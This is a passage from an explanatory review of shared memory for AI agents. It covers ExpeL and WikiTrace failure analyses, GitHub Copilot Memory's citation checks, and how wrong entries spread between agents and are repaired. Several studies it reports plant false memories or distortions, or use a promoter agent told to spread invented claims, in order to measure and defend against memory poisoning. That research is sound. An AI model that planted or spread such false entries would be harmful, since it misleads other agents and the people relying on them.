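A rule from ExpeL, which Lee and colleagues ran for comparison, shows what an agent could gain from such a link. In one type of ALFWorld task, the agent has to examine an object under a desk lamp. According to the rule, the task was complete once the lamp was on and the object was at the lamp's location, "either on the surface or in your hand".

In fact, the agent must be holding the object. When ExpeL added those words, it had read a successful run that showed this. The agent had turned on the lamp at turn 4 with a pencil lying beside it, but the task didn't end until turn 8, when the agent picked up the pencil. The label "success" didn't show which action mattered, and ExpeL drew the wrong conclusion.

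An agent with this rule later had to look at a vase under the lamp. It turned on the lamp, left the vase on the desk and declared the task finished. It failed a task it could solve without memory. ExpeL keeps no link from a rule to the runs it came from, so the agent could not check the rule against them.

Lee and colleagues collected 355 failures of this kind from five memory systems, including their own. In each case, the agent had solved the task in all three runs without memory and then failed it with memory. A language model compared the failed run with a successful one, found where they diverged and chose a cause.

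| Cause | Failures | Example |
|---|---|---|
| The agent followed a wrong item | 70 | The lamp rule |
| It used a sound item outside its scope | 41 | A lesson recommended replying by text to contacts who ask for information. The agent texted someone who had asked only for an order and a payment request. |
| It misread a sound item | 45 | A lesson explained that the items in an order can change only once. The agent concluded that it could change the address repeatedly. |
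| It overlooked a better item | 28 | The agent followed a rule about searching contacts but ignored one about requesting every page, so it found five of six friends. |
| The model found no link to memory | 171 | The agent added $250 to a payment account before sending money, which no lesson had suggested. |

The first four rows account for 184 failures, or 52%. Checking the source would be most useful for the 111 failures in the first two rows. A language model assigned the categories by reading the agents' written reasoning, which may not reveal the real cause of an action.

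### Separating harm from chance

Average scores hide these failures whenever memory helps on a larger number of other tasks. Lee and colleagues therefore report two rates:

gain = *P*(success with memory | failure without memory)

regression = *P*(failure with memory | success without memory)

They treat a task as a success without memory if the agent solved it in at least two of three runs.

Regression to the mean is easy to mistake for harm caused by memory. Suppose an agent solves a task 80% of the time, and the task counts as solved if the agent succeeds in at least two of three runs. The chance of that is 0.8³ + 3 × 0.8² × 0.2, or about 90%. But a later run with memory would have a 20% chance of failing even if the memory had no effect.

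To measure this effect, the researchers ran the agent three more times without memory and compared the results with the original ones. The agent failed 9.7% of the tasks it had originally solved. A memory system that did nothing would therefore show a regression of about 9.7%. The table compares this baseline with WikiTrace and with a version that provided the same insights but no access to their sources. The scores are averages over eight sets of tasks from five benchmarks.

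| Memory | Average score | Regression |
|---|---|---|
| None | 79.5 | 9.7% (rerun) |
| Lessons alone | 87.0 | 6.5% |
| WikiTrace | 90.2 | 4.5% |

Both kinds of memory made the agents more reliable on tasks they could already solve, but memory may still have caused some failures. If 10 of 100 solved tasks would have failed by chance, a memory that prevents seven of those failures and causes two new ones leaves five failures, still below the baseline of 10. Regression measures only the net result, so finding the two failures that memory caused requires studying individual runs.

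Chance also affects the 355 failures, even though the agent had solved each task three times. An agent that solves a task 80% of the time has a 51% chance of solving it three times in a row. Chance probably explains many of the 171 failures with no link to memory.

The rate of gain needs the same correction, since an agent sometimes solves a previously failed task without help. Subtracting the rerun rate leaves a gain of 35 percentage points with WikiTrace, 27 with lessons alone, and 7 to 14 with the three earlier systems in the comparison: ExpeL, Agent Workflow Memory and ReasoningBank, which retrieves written strategies by similarity. The earlier systems' average scores were 80.3 to 81.7, and their regression was about the same as or higher than the rerun baseline. ExpeL normally retries failed tasks and compares the attempts, but it couldn't do so here because the test allowed only one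 pass over a fixed set of runs.

### What access to the source added

WikiTrace scored 10.7 points higher than no memory, but the lessons alone accounted for 7.5 of those points. About half of the remaining 3.2 points came from PlanCraft, a Minecraft crafting benchmark where scores varied widely between trials. On PlanCraft tasks with unfamiliar target items, for example, WikiTrace averaged 81.3 (standard deviation 8.5) and lessons alone averaged 73.0 (standard deviation 10.7). Still, WikiTrace averaged higher than lessons alone on all eight sets of tasks. It also did so on three sets with a second model, GLM-5.3-flash, by an average of 1.8 points.

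Lee and colleagues attribute the improvement to the source runs, but the two versions also had different prompts. Only WikiTrace's prompt labelled each insight with its source and warned that insights from failed runs could be wrong. In the three text-based benchmarks (ALFWorld, ScienceWorld and PlanCraft), WikiTrace agents did better than agents given only the insights, even in runs where they never opened a source. In those runs, the WikiTrace agents also reported using 19% to 28% fewer insights. Part of the benefit may therefore come from warning the agent to be selective, which takes almost no extra work.

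The sources probably helped too. In the same three benchmarks, agents opened a source in 22% of runs on easy tasks and 44% on hard ones. WikiTrace's lead over lessons alone was 1.8 points larger on easy tasks and 4.1 points larger on hard ones when the agent opened a source than when it didn't. The agents chose when to open one, so the two groups of runs could differ in other ways.

The agent's reason for looking mattered more. WikiTrace led by 10.4 points when something had gone wrong or the agent doubted an insight, and by 3.7 points when nothing was wrong. The lead was largest, at 17.3 points, when an attempt had failed and the agent wanted one specific fact. Agents most often opened a source for a routine check before starting, but the lead there was only 3.4 points. An agent with little time to read could therefore save most of its checks for when it is stuck or in doubt.

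In one PlanCraft case, an insight from a failed run wrongly ruled out a crafting method that another insight recommended. The WikiTrace agent opened the successful run, saw that the method had worked, and completed the task. An agent given the same insights without their sources followed the wrong insight and failed.

WikiTrace cost 1.17 times as much per task as using lessons alone. Its main practical limit is that every insight must fit in the prompt. A large shared store would first need a way to select insights, and Lee and colleagues leave that problem open.

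### Checking facts against current code

GitHub, which hosts software projects, uses another kind of check in Copilot Memory. Three of its Copilot products share this store: an agent that writes code, one that reviews changes and an assistant for the command line. When one of them finds something useful about a project, it can store the fact with a reason and citations to particular lines of code.

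In an example from GitHub, the review agent notices that an experienced developer has updated the same version number in the client software, the server and the documentation. It stores a memory that the three must match and cites the line in each file. An agent that later changes one of the numbers can see from the memory that it should change the others. If a new developer updates only one, the review agent can point out the omission.

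At the start of a session, the program adds the project's most recent memories to the prompt. The agent is instructed to read the cited lines before it relies on a memory, and to store a corrected version if those lines contradict the memory or no longer exist. The agent checks the current branch, the version of the code it is working on, because a convention can hold on one branch but not another.

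GitHub also considered a background service to remove duplicates and outdated facts, but decided against it because it would be complex and expensive, and agents would still have to deal with changes when they read a memory. Checking memories on use means that each agent repeats the work, but it can catch changes that happened after a fact was stored. The curator that Suresh and colleagues tested checks a lesson when writing it, so it can't detect later changes until it returns to the entry.

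Access to stored facts depends on permissions for the code. According to GitHub's documentation, agents can store facts about a project only while working for someone who can change its code, and can use them only within that project. Some facts come from proposed changes that the developers never accepted. GitHub relies on the check to stop agents from acting on these unless the current code supports them. Since May 2026, users asked for permission to store a memory have also been told whether the memory will be private or visible to all contributors, according to GitHub's *Copilot Memory has more controls for deletion, scope, and the Copilot CLI* (2026).

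### GitHub's tests and the 28-day rule

GitHub first tested the system by planting false memories that contradicted the code. It reports that agents consistently checked the citations, noticed the contradictions and corrected the entries, but it doesn't say how many cases there were. The planted citations pointed to irrelevant or nonexistent code, which is relatively easy to detect. A citation to a real line that seems to support a wrong conclusion would be a harder test.

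In a second test, agents built up memories from past work on each project, and an unusually large share of those memories came from abandoned branches. Using them raised the review agent's precision (the share of its comments that were right) by 3% and its recall (the share of real problems it found) by 4%.

GitHub then compared results with and without memory. Developers merged 90% of the coding agent's proposed changes when it had memory and 83% when it didn't. Positive feedback on review comments rose from 75% to 77% with memory. Both differences were statistically significant (*p* < 0.00001). This is better evidence of practical value than a benchmark, although a change that developers accept can still contain mistakes. The comparison doesn't show how much the citation checks contributed, because it didn't test memory without them.

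As GitHub's engineers describe it, Copilot Memory's check is an instruction to a language model, which can skip it or misread the code. GitHub's *Copilot Memory now on by default for Pro and Pro+ users* (2026) therefore goes too far in claiming that, because of the checks, agents never use outdated or inaccurate information.

In January 2026, GitHub announced that memories would expire automatically after 28 days. But its documentation now applies that limit only to unused memories, and the 28 days may restart whenever an agent successfully checks and uses one. This is a smaller change than it seems, because the original instructions already encouraged agents to store useful memories again, which renewed their dates. Agents can now also upvote memories they have verified and downvote outdated ones, according to the documentation for VS Code, Microsoft's code editor.

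A fact that agents use every week can therefore stay in the store indefinitely, while one needed only for an annual release will probably disappear before the next release. VS Code's documentation recommends keeping team-reviewed requirements in the project's own files, where the 28-day limit doesn't apply.

### Why general advice is harder to check

Citations suit facts about code because the agent can read the code that the fact describes. If a memory gives the location of a setting, the agent can confirm or refute it in seconds by opening the file. However, reading three version numbers shows only whether they match, not whether the project requires them to. If they differ, the agent still has to judge whether someone made a mistake or the project dropped the rule.

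Preferences are harder to verify. GitHub stores them with citations too, sometimes including the user's own words, but the agent can only use its "best judgment" about whether they still apply. A quotation proves that the user once made a request, but that request may not cover the current task.

Checking a line of code can't confirm that advice is right. In the online shop, agent A advised rerunning the checkout tests. A citation to those tests would still have been valid when agent B read the advice, although the advice was wrong for B's fault. With a link to A's run, B could have found the "connection refused" message there, compared it with its own error message and seen that the two problems were different.

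The lesson from B's run would pass the same check. An agent that opened the run would find support for the lesson, because B had followed A's advice and got lucky. Lee and colleagues avoided this problem in their tests by building WikiTrace's memory only from runs where the agent had no memory to follow.

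## How a wrong entry spreads and outlasts its source

A wrong entry can mislead the agents that read it and also shape the runs from which the distiller writes its next entries.

### The path of a wrong entry

The online shop's checkout lesson followed the whole path:

1. Admission: agent A's advice to rerun failed checkout tests entered the store.
2. Retrieval: a similarity search returned A's entry to agent B.
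3. Adoption: B followed the advice.
4. Write-back: B's lucky success went into the store, with A's advice inside the run.
5. New lesson: the distiller wrote a similar lesson from B's run.

An agent can also take a shorter route by restating an entry directly as a new one.

*More Memory, Worse Agents* (Wang, Panaganti and Zhou, 2026) distinguishes error propagation from error reproduction. In error propagation, a wrong entry affects the agents that retrieve it, as when B reran the tests instead of looking for the timing fault. In error reproduction, the error reappears in a new entry derived from runs that the old entry influenced. Deleting A's entry would stop agents from retrieving it, but it would not fully repair the store, because the lesson from B's run would still be there.

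### A simple model of the spread

A small model with invented numbers gives a sense of how fast this can happen. Suppose agents read each copy of a wrong entry *r* = 10 times a week. A reader adopts it with probability *a* = 0.3, and an adoption leads to a new copy with probability *w* = 0.2, by either route. Each copy then produces this many new ones a week:

*r* × *a* × *w* = 10 × 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.6

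If maintenance removes a share *d* = 0.25 of the existing copies each week, *N* copies become:

*N*′ = *N*(1 + *raw* − *d*) = *N*(1 + 0.6 − 0.25) = 1.35*N*

At that rate, one copy becomes an average of about 20 in ten weeks, though a single entry has about a 13% chance of disappearing in the first week without leaving a copy.

The growth slows and then stops once the copies have to share the same readers. Suppose agents search for advice on this subject 100 times a week and each search returns one copy. Ten copies are enough to fill every search. After that, the store gains at most 100 × 0.3 × 0.2 = 6 copies a week, and the number levels off at 24, where maintenance also removes six a week. By then, agents adopt the error 30 times a week, up from three when there was one copy. Copies beyond the tenth don't reach any more readers, but they make the entry look better supported and leave more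 copies for maintenance to find.

While copies of an entry are still few, they multiply only if *raw* is greater than *d*, whether the entry is right or wrong. Doubling the removal rate to 50% would slow the error's growth to 10% a week. Halving both adoption and write-back would cut the new copies to 0.15 per existing copy, and the number of copies would shrink by 10% a week.

In practice the probabilities would change over time, because readers may trust a claim more after seeing it several times and may drop it once it causes obvious failures.

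### How strong is the evidence for reproduction?

Wang and colleagues describe reproduction as a chain:

old lesson → run → runs given to the distiller → new lesson

They break the chance that one use of the distiller adds a harmful descendant to the store into three probabilities:

*P* = *q* × *α* × *η*

Here *q* is the probability that the distiller's input includes a run whose agent had a harmful lesson in its prompt. Given such an input, *α* is the probability that the new lesson is harmful too, and *η* is the probability that the store then admits it. With invented values of 0.5, 0.4 and 0.5, their product is 10%. A developer can lower *q* by keeping runs with harmful lessons in their prompts out of the distiller's input, *α* by improving the distiller, or *η* by testing its output.

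The formula doesn't show that one harmful lesson causes another, so the researchers looked for a connection by recording which stored lessons were in an agent's prompt during each run. These were the "parents" of any new lesson from that run. They flagged a lesson as harmful if agents' success rate was at least five percentage points lower on test tasks where they retrieved it than on tasks where they didn't. In most of the six settings, lessons with a flagged parent were more likely to be flagged themselves. The largest gap was 55 points, with the model Llama-4-Scout on ALFWorld.

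This is weak evidence. A harmless lesson is flagged if agents retrieve it mainly on hard tasks, and they probably retrieve its descendants on the same tasks. The team doesn't report how many lessons were in each group or how it calculated the error bars, and it describes the result only as consistent with reproduction. To test reproduction directly, researchers would plant a wrong lesson, let agents work with it, delete it, and then compare new lessons drawn from those runs with lessons from runs that never involved it. The study has no such test, so reproduction remains plausible but undemonstrated.

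### Keeping the runs and discarding the guidance

The remedy that Wang and colleagues propose, Anti-Persistence, stores runs and their outcomes but no lessons. When a task arrives, the system can write guidance for it from similar past runs, and it throws the guidance away when the task ends. It has four ways of using the runs:

- "None" gives the agent up to five similar runs as they are.
- "Imitation" extracts patterns of action from successful runs.
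- "Strategic" turns successful runs into a plan with subgoals.
- "Corrective" turns failed runs into a list of mistakes to avoid, with one success for contrast if there is one.

To choose among them, the system looks up the ten most similar past tasks and compares how well each mode did on them:

score = average reward + 0.5√(ln *n* / *n*_mode)

The reward is 1 for a success and 0 for a failure, minus 0.05 if the mode needed an extra call to the language model. Closer and more recent tasks count more in the average. The second term gives a bonus to modes with few trials, where *n* is the number of past tasks found and *n*_mode is the number of those that used the mode.

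The researchers illustrate the process with a constructed task, heating an egg and putting it on the dining table. Corrective guidance has the highest score, so the system retrieves three failures. In these, the agent tried to heat a tomato it wasn't holding, put a potato on the table before heating it, and searched the cupboards for a microwave that was in plain view. The system writes a rule against each mistake, and the agent completes the task in six steps. Afterwards, the system discards the rules but keeps the run in the store.

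### Results after ten rounds

Each system went through ten rounds of 50 practice tasks. After every round, the researchers froze its memory and tested it on separate tasks. The table gives the percentage of test tasks completed after the last round. "Lessons" means stored lessons without the runs, and "both" means the two together.

| Model and benchmark | No memory | Runs | Lessons | Both | Reflexion | Anti-Persistence |
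|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-4-Scout, ALFWorld | 29.3 | 41.6 | 42.7 | 33.3 | 46.7 | 54.7 |
| Llama-4-Scout, WebShop | 33.3 | 45.3 | 37.3 | 35.3 | 45.3 | 46.3 |
| Llama-4-Scout, ScienceWorld | 9.4 | 20.0 | 18.9 | 7.2 | 22.8 | 30.6 |
| Qwen3-Coder-Next, ALFWorld | 70.4 | 84.4 | 84.7 | 81.9 | 87.3 | 96.0 |
| Qwen3-Coder-Next, WebShop | 36.0 | 50.7 | 38.3 | 47.0 | 47.3 | 54.0 |
| Qwen3-Coder-Next, ScienceWorld | 27.2 | 43.8 | 34.0 | 36.3 | 33.9 | 52.6 |
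| Gemma-4-31B, ALFWorld | 72.7 | 96.0 | 92.7 | 95.3 | 98.0 | 97.3 |
| Gemma-4-31B, WebShop | 43.3 | 48.0 | 45.3 | 51.3 | 50.0 | 53.3 |
| Gemma-4-31B, ScienceWorld | 44.2 | 51.7 | 46.7 | 56.3 | 44.5 | 54.1 |
| Average | 40.6 | 53.5 | 49.0 | 49.3 | 52.9 | 59.9 |

Anti-Persistence had the highest score in seven of the nine settings. Reflexion won on ALFWorld with Gemma, and storing both runs and lessons won on ScienceWorld with Gemma. Each led by about one test task, so neither result is good evidence against Anti-Persistence. Anti-Persistence also needed slightly fewer language model calls than storing runs, 9.3 per task instead of 9.5.

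The paper's title overstates its results. Adding lessons to stored runs lowered the average from 53.5% to 49.3%, but agents with both still did better than agents without memory in eight of the nine settings. The decline was clearest with Llama-4-Scout, which got worse in later rounds when it had both kinds of memory, especially on ScienceWorld.

Anti-Persistence's advantage also depends on its settings. The team tried eight other values for how many runs or past outcomes to retrieve and how quickly old outcomes lose weight. On WebShop with Qwen, all eight scored between 44.7% and 50.0%, below the 50.7% from simply storing runs. On ALFWorld, all eight did better than storing runs.

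### Reuse or reproduction?

A closer comparison changed only whether the system discarded its guidance or stored it for later tasks. Discarding it raised Llama-4-Scout's success rate from 26.7% to 54.7% on ALFWorld and from 34.0% to 46.3% on WebShop. Qwen's success rate rose from 92.7% to 96.0% on ALFWorld and from 47.3% to 54.0% on WebShop.

This is good evidence that storing such guidance did harm in these tests, but it doesn't show how. The system wrote each piece of guidance for one task, so an agent that found it later could easily apply it to a task it didn't fit. That would lower scores even if no error reappeared in a new lesson.

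Another result suggests that directly reusing stored entries can be enough to lower performance. The researchers had GPT-5.5 screen new skills and added the approved ones to Anti-Persistence as a fixed layer of memory. Success on WebShop fell from 56.0% to 44.0%. The layer never changed, so an error in it could not have led to new errors there. In a system that stored only lessons, the same screening had raised the score from 38.7% to 46.0%. Neither comparison has error bars.

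Anti-Persistence doesn't remove feedback completely. Deleting temporary guidance prevents later agents from reading it, but the actions it influenced stay in the store as part of the run. If a wrong rule led an agent to search the cupboards first and the agent succeeded anyway, a later distiller could read that run and recommend the cupboards again. A lucky success recorded in the outcome log also makes the system more likely to choose the same mode next time.

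The method also loses the benefit of writing a good lesson once and reusing it. Each agent in these experiments learned only from its own runs, so the results don't show how the method would work in a store with many contributors.

### Distorted records that survive updates

A wrong entry can last by surviving each round of maintenance, even if no other entries are derived from it. In *MemDoctor*, Jiang, Liao and colleagues (2026) planted errors in the memory of an assistant that holds long conversations containing text and images. After each turn, the assistant's model writes a record and either adds it to memory or merges it into a similar one.

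In 133 cases, the researchers replaced a fact in the memory with a plausible wrong value, replayed the rest of the conversation with all its merges, and asked a question that depended on the fact. Any change to a memory alters the model's later output somewhat, so for comparison they repeated each replay with an edit that only reordered the sentences of the same records.

At the end of the conversation, 80% of the distortions were still in memory. The assistant gave a wrong answer in 45% of cases with the distortion and in 2% with the reordered sentences. In 97% of its wrong answers, it quoted a distorted record as evidence. Distortion raised the failure rate by 68 percentage points when no other record or image contained the fact, and by 10 points when one did.

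The team then corrected only the planted error and asked again. Across all the types of error they planted, this fixed 209 of 267 wrong answers. Another 55 were chance changes or also occurred in the comparison, leaving three that the correction failed to fix. This is much stronger causal evidence than the audit of parent lessons. But Jiang and colleagues selected errors that would change an answer, so the rates don't show how often ordinary mistakes do damage. They also studied one assistant's memory, not a store with several writers.

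MemDoctor, the repair system built on these findings, has the same model work backwards from its answer. The model checks whether the records it read contain the necessary facts, then whether other records do, then whether an earlier version of a record did. If none do, it rewrites the record from the original conversation. With a 4B model, this raised accuracy on a benchmark of such conversations from 72.7% to 75.6%. It corrected 94 of 467 wrong answers but made 44 of 1,244 right answers wrong.

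Distortions were the hardest errors to diagnose. When the researchers didn't tell the model that its answer was wrong, it found no problem in two thirds of these cases, because the answer agreed with the record. The system can't detect an error that every record and every earlier version repeats. A wrong claim that agents have copied many times within a shared store would be hard to detect for the same reason.

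### False claims in a network of agents

In *False Belief Dissemination, Persistence and Mitigation in Multi-Agent Social Networks*, Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026) planted false claims to study how such claims spread between agents. They invented 540 claims about things that don't exist. The claims ranged from quite believable, such as a new member joining a real music group, to impossible, such as one about the largest prime number.

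Each test had six agents, one of which had instructions to promote the claim. The other five, the "honest" agents, were free to accept it, reject it or say they were uncertain. The agents could exchange messages, keep private notes and search a small simulated web that they all shared. At the start, its pages covered related subjects but never mentioned the invented thing. The promoter then published an article, and in each of ten rounds every agent did the following:

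1. It searched the web with the claim as its query and read the top three results.
2. It stated its position and sent a message to its neighbours.
3. It updated its private notes.
4. It published a supporting article if it accepted the claim.

The models accepted at most 9.1% of the claims when asked about them directly, with no articles or messages. After ten rounds, acceptance among the honest agents ranged from 33.7% to 96.0%, depending on the model and on which agents could message each other. The table gives results for groups in which every agent could message every other. The middle column shows results when the promoter used the same model as the honest agents. The last column shows results when the promoter used the small model Qwen3-8B, in a test covering 100 of the claims.

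| Honest agents' model | Asked directly | Promoter with the same model | Promoter with Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 0.0% | 96.0% | 93.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 2.2% | 87.7% | 73.2% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 9.1% | 64.7% | 81.2% |
| GPT-5.5 | 2.6% | 52.3% | 30.6% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.6% | 47.2% | 10.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.2% | 34.0% | 17.6% |

GPT-5.5 and the Claude models accepted far fewer claims when a weaker model promoted them, so their apparent resistance depended partly on which model wrote the article.

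Accepting a claim was sometimes reasonable. If the only pages on a new band member say she joined, a careful reader might believe it too. But that doesn't justify accepting impossible claims, which the four Qwen models did 82.4% of the time, compared with 97.8% for the most plausible ones.

### What carried the claims, and what corrected them

Acceptance depended mostly on the shared web. Yu and colleagues tested Qwen3-8B with the channels switched on and off. Acceptance was 85.0% with web search alone, 27.5% with messages alone, and 6.6% with private notes alone. With all three, it was 84.4%, no higher than with search alone.

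The design includes a loop in which convinced agents publish more articles, but acceptance stayed high even when the honest agents never published anything. One article in a store that everyone searches was apparently enough. In the terms of the spread model, the first copy already reached every reader, so further copies could add little. These experiments are therefore better evidence for error propagation than for reproduction.

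This also explains why acceptance barely changed after the promoter left. In tests with Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, the researchers withdrew the promoter at round 5 but left its articles and the other agents' notes in place. Between rounds 5 and 10, average acceptance changed by less than one percentage point at every level of plausibility. Leaving the promoter active added at most 2.6 points.

Corrections had a larger effect. The table shows tests with Qwen3-8B, in which the promoter withdrew before any correction appeared.

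| Measure | Honest agents accepting the claim |
|---|---|
| None | 84.4% |
| Labels marking the original pages as official | 83.4% |
| A reminder to think independently and judge the evidence | 79.7% |
| Articles refuting the claim, from round 6 | 57.1% |
| A correction sent to every honest agent, from round 6 | 27.8% |

The official labels did little, probably because the labelled pages contained nothing about the claim. The refuting articles could be crowded out by false ones because a search returned only three results, whereas the direct correction reached every agent. Even after that correction, more than a quarter of the agents still accepted the claim. The researchers knew which claims were false, but a company can send a correction only after someone discovers the mistake. A stronger model might also respond better than Qwen3-8B.

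An earlier study, *When Agents "Misremember" Collectively* (Xu, An and colleagues, 2026), tested whether a false belief stays with an agent once the group has gone. A group of agents insisted on wrong answers to questions that the tested agent could answer correctly alone. The tested agent then answered each question during the conversation, and again later with only a summary of the conversation as its memory. How often the group's mistake persisted varied greatly by model. GPT-5 gave the wrong answer to 27.4% of these questions during the conversation but to only 3.0% from the summary. Qwen3-235B's error rate fell from 67.0% to 47.7%, while Llama3.1-8B's rose from 61.7% to 85.1%.

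### When later agents reduce errors

Passing text from agent to agent can also improve it. In *Hallucination Cascade*, Jamshidi, Moradi Dakhel and colleagues (2026) had chains of two or three agents write about ten well-known subjects, including photosynthesis, vaccines and the Roman Empire. Each agent received the original question and all the earlier answers, then wrote a new answer. The researchers split every answer into single claims and scored each claim from 0 to 1, with higher scores for unsupported or false claims.

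In chains of three, the average score fell from 0.422 for the first answer to 0.272 for the last. Factual accuracy, a separate measure, fell slightly, from 0.789 to 0.769. The researchers also followed individual claims from each answer to the next:

| What happened to the claim | Share |
|---|---|
| The next agent corrected it | 35.2% |
| An error remained | 21.3% |
| An error became weaker | 19.4% |
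| The claim disappeared | 11.4% |
| An error became worse | 7.3% |
| A true claim became wrong or was needlessly lost | 3.8% |
| The meaning changed in some other way | 1.6% |

Error scores improved much more often than they worsened. But they fell partly because the answers contained fewer claims, and so fewer false ones. This would also explain why accuracy fell at the same time.

The order of the models probably exaggerates the improvement. GPT-5.3's average score matches the average for the first position to six decimal places, and Llama-3-70B's matches the score for the third. The main test therefore seems to have always put GPT-5.3 first and Llama last, so part of the fall in score could come from the change of model. In a separate test, Jamshidi and colleagues varied the order. The two chains that ended with GPT-5.3 finished at 0.326 and 0.338, while GPT-5.3 averaged 0.418 when it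 wrote first. With the same model in both positions, the score still improves, but by about 0.08 or 0.09 instead of 0.15.

The conditions differed from those in the false-belief network. Agents in the chain were revising an answer to the original question, so reconsidering earlier claims was part of their task. They were also writing about subjects their training covers well. A model can compare a mistake about photosynthesis with what it learned in training, but it learned nothing there about an invented band member or a particular company's test database. The chain ended after two or three answers, and nothing from it went into a store where other agents might find it months later.

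No experiment changed these conditions one at a time, so it isn't certain which mattered most. Access to other evidence is the best-supported explanation. In the MemDoctor tests, a distortion did nearly seven times as much damage when no other record held the fact, and Li and colleagues found that readers rarely questioned a false entry when the store held no competing entry. By this reasoning, a shared store is both most useful and most dangerous for local details that an agent can't get from anywhere else.

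### How learning from a common source removes diversity

Agents can supply competing evidence only if some of them still think or act differently. March's *Exploration and Exploitation in Organizational Learning* (1991) uses a simple simulation to explain how an organisation can lose such differences. Its members learn from a common "code" of rules and beliefs, and their own beliefs in turn change the code. A shared store and its agents have a similar relationship.

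The simulated world has 30 facts, each with a value of 1 or −1. There are 50 members, who start with random beliefs of 1, −1 or 0 (no opinion) about each fact. The code starts with no opinions. In every round:

1. Wherever a member differs from the code and the code has an opinion, the member adopts the code's belief with probability *p*₁.
2. The code looks at the members who are right about more facts than it is. If most of them disagree with it about a fact, it may change to their view.

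The chance that the code keeps its old belief is (1 − *p*₂)^*k*, where *p*₂ sets how fast the code learns and *k* is how many more of the better-informed members disagree with it than agree. Nobody observes the facts directly, so knowledge improves only because the code imitates these members and all the members imitate the code.

Eventually, the members and the code agree on everything, right or wrong, and their beliefs can no longer change. March found that they ended up knowing the most when the code learned quickly from members who learned slowly from the code. Members who learned quickly reached agreement sooner but ended up knowing less.

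A calculation for a single fact shows why. Suppose the code is wrong about it and five members are right. If the code hasn't changed its mind after three rounds, the expected number of members who are still right is:

fast learners (*p*₁ = 0.9): 5 × 0.1³ = 0.005

slow learners (*p*₁ = 0.1): 5 × 0.9³ ≈ 3.6

Members usually benefit from following the code, because it is right more often than the average member. But the code can learn only from members who disagree with it, and the fast learners have almost certainly abandoned the right answer before the code could learn it from them.

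A mixture of fast and slow learners did better than a uniform group with the same average speed. When everyone learned quickly, replacing a moderate share of members each round also improved the code. The newcomers knew less on average than the people they replaced, but they helped because their knowledge was different. Turnover mattered most when the facts changed. Without it, the code improved for a while and then became no better than guessing, because everyone already agreed and nobody noticed the changes. With 10% turnover per round, the code stayed moderately accurate.

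CoMem attributes the failures of unfiltered sharing to this kind of convergence but doesn't measure it. March's model explains the mechanism but doesn't show how strong it is among AI agents. The model is too optimistic in assuming that the code can always identify the better-informed members, since a real store has to rely on imperfect outcome labels. It is also too pessimistic in some ways, because agents can observe their surroundings, so a failed test can contradict the store even when every agent has read the same advice.

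Agents can also recover their independence more easily than March's members. A member who adopts the code's belief loses the old one, but reading an entry doesn't change an agent's weights, so the entry stops affecting the agent once a program leaves it out of the prompt. A developer could therefore run a small share of tasks without the store to collect evidence unaffected by the store's entries. This might provide some of the benefits of turnover, although agents that use the same model would still tend to make the same mistakes.

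Agents or their users may be reluctant to take on such tasks, because an agent working without a mostly reliable store would often do worse on its own task, even if its run later helped everyone else. In March's simulation, the slow learners contributed most of the new knowledge, while the fast learners gained most from it. The developer would probably have to assign these tasks deliberately and choose ones where a failure does little harm.

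## Removing a wrong entry and what was derived from it

Deleting the original checkout lesson would leave the entries derived from it in the shop's memory store, and ordinary memory software often deletes only the original. *MEMOREPAIR* (Zhao, Dai and colleagues, 2026) tested six memory systems, including Mem0, after stored items had become invalid. Between 70% and 94% of the affected items, including those derived from the originals, were still available to agents afterwards.

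A fuller repair has six steps:

1. Notice that agents are doing something wrong.
2. Find the entry responsible.
3. Suspend it, so that no agent can retrieve it during the repair.
4. Trace its descendants, meaning the entries derived from it directly or through other entries, and suspend those too.
5. Delete the descendants or rebuild them from evidence that doesn't depend on the wrong entry.
6. Test that the behaviour has gone and that useful entries remain.

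### Finding and suspending the entry

The harm from a wrong entry can be hard to notice. In the shop, every run that followed the checkout lesson ended in "success", so someone would have had to spot the wrong discounts to know the lesson needed removing.

A wrong entry is easier to find with more than one kind of evidence. *MemAudit* (2026) describes a method that replays a failed task to estimate which entries caused the failure, and also looks for entries that fit oddly with the rest of the store. In a question-answering test with GPT-4o, planted entries still had their effect in 32% of cases after a clean-up that used only replay, and in 46% after one that used only the search for odd entries. Using both reduced this to zero, though the figure was 10% with a DeepSeek model. The method may work less well in other settings. *From Faulty Memories to Corrected Actions* (Wang, Yu and colleagues,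 2026) adapted it to simulated shopping, travel and customer-support tasks, where it removed only 31% of the faulty memories.

Zhao and colleagues suspend the entry and everything known to derive from it before rebuilding starts. Skipping this step roughly halved the repair time in their tests, but agents could use every affected item until the repair finished. An agent that is already running needs separate treatment because its prompt may contain the entry. *Forgetting Without Restarting* (2026) reports that deleting a stored record changed nothing for a running agent, whose answer, summary, plan and cache still contained the information. Redoing only the affected steps removed the information and used about a ninth as many tokens as a full restart.

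### A small derivation graph

A derivation graph shows which entries a language model had in its prompt when it wrote another. In this invented example from the shop, the letters stand for entries:

- A: "The test database starts in four seconds." (It takes forty.)
- B: "Refund tests need a customer with a saved card."
- C: "Wait five seconds for the test database before running tests."
- D: "Wait five seconds for the test database, which loses its data every night."
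- E: "The test database loses its data every night."

A was in the prompt when the model wrote B and C. C repeats A's mistake, while B is correct and owes nothing to A. The model later merged C with E, which has no connection to A, and the result was D:

A → B

A → C → D ← E

| Repair | Entries left | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Delete only A | B, C, D, E | Agents still read "wait five seconds" in C and D. |
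| Delete everything that saw A, directly or through another entry | E | The mistake has gone, but so has B, which was correct. |
| Delete the same entries, then rebuild from surviving evidence | E and a new B | B returns from its own run. D isn't needed, because without C it would only repeat E. |

If C's run recorded how long the database really took, the model could also write a correct version of C.

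The last repair works only if the store still has E, the runs and the arrows, and lossy merging can destroy all of them. Suppose the system had deleted C and E after writing D, without recording where D came from. A program starting from A could no longer find D. A person who found D would know that the waiting time was wrong, but deleting D would also lose the only note about the nightly data loss. The record can also disappear by accident, as when IBM's early pipeline dropped the support counts from its merged rules.

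Even a few missing links can cause a repair to miss many affected items, because losing one link can hide everything beyond it. When Zhao and colleagues removed 1% of the links at random, 17.7% of the affected items stayed available to agents after the repair. When they removed 5%, 61.8% did. These figures are roughly what one would expect if finding a typical item required about 19 links to all be intact (1 − 0.99¹⁹ ≈ 17% and 1 − 0.95¹⁹ ≈ 62%).

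### Recording everything the writer saw

A developer could ask the model to name its sources, but when Li and colleagues tried this, the Qwen agents named no shared entries. *Forget the Lineage* (Ameur, Mokhtari and Bouzefrane, 2026) uses a stricter method called the sound rule. It records everything in the model's prompt at the time of writing as a parent of the new entry.

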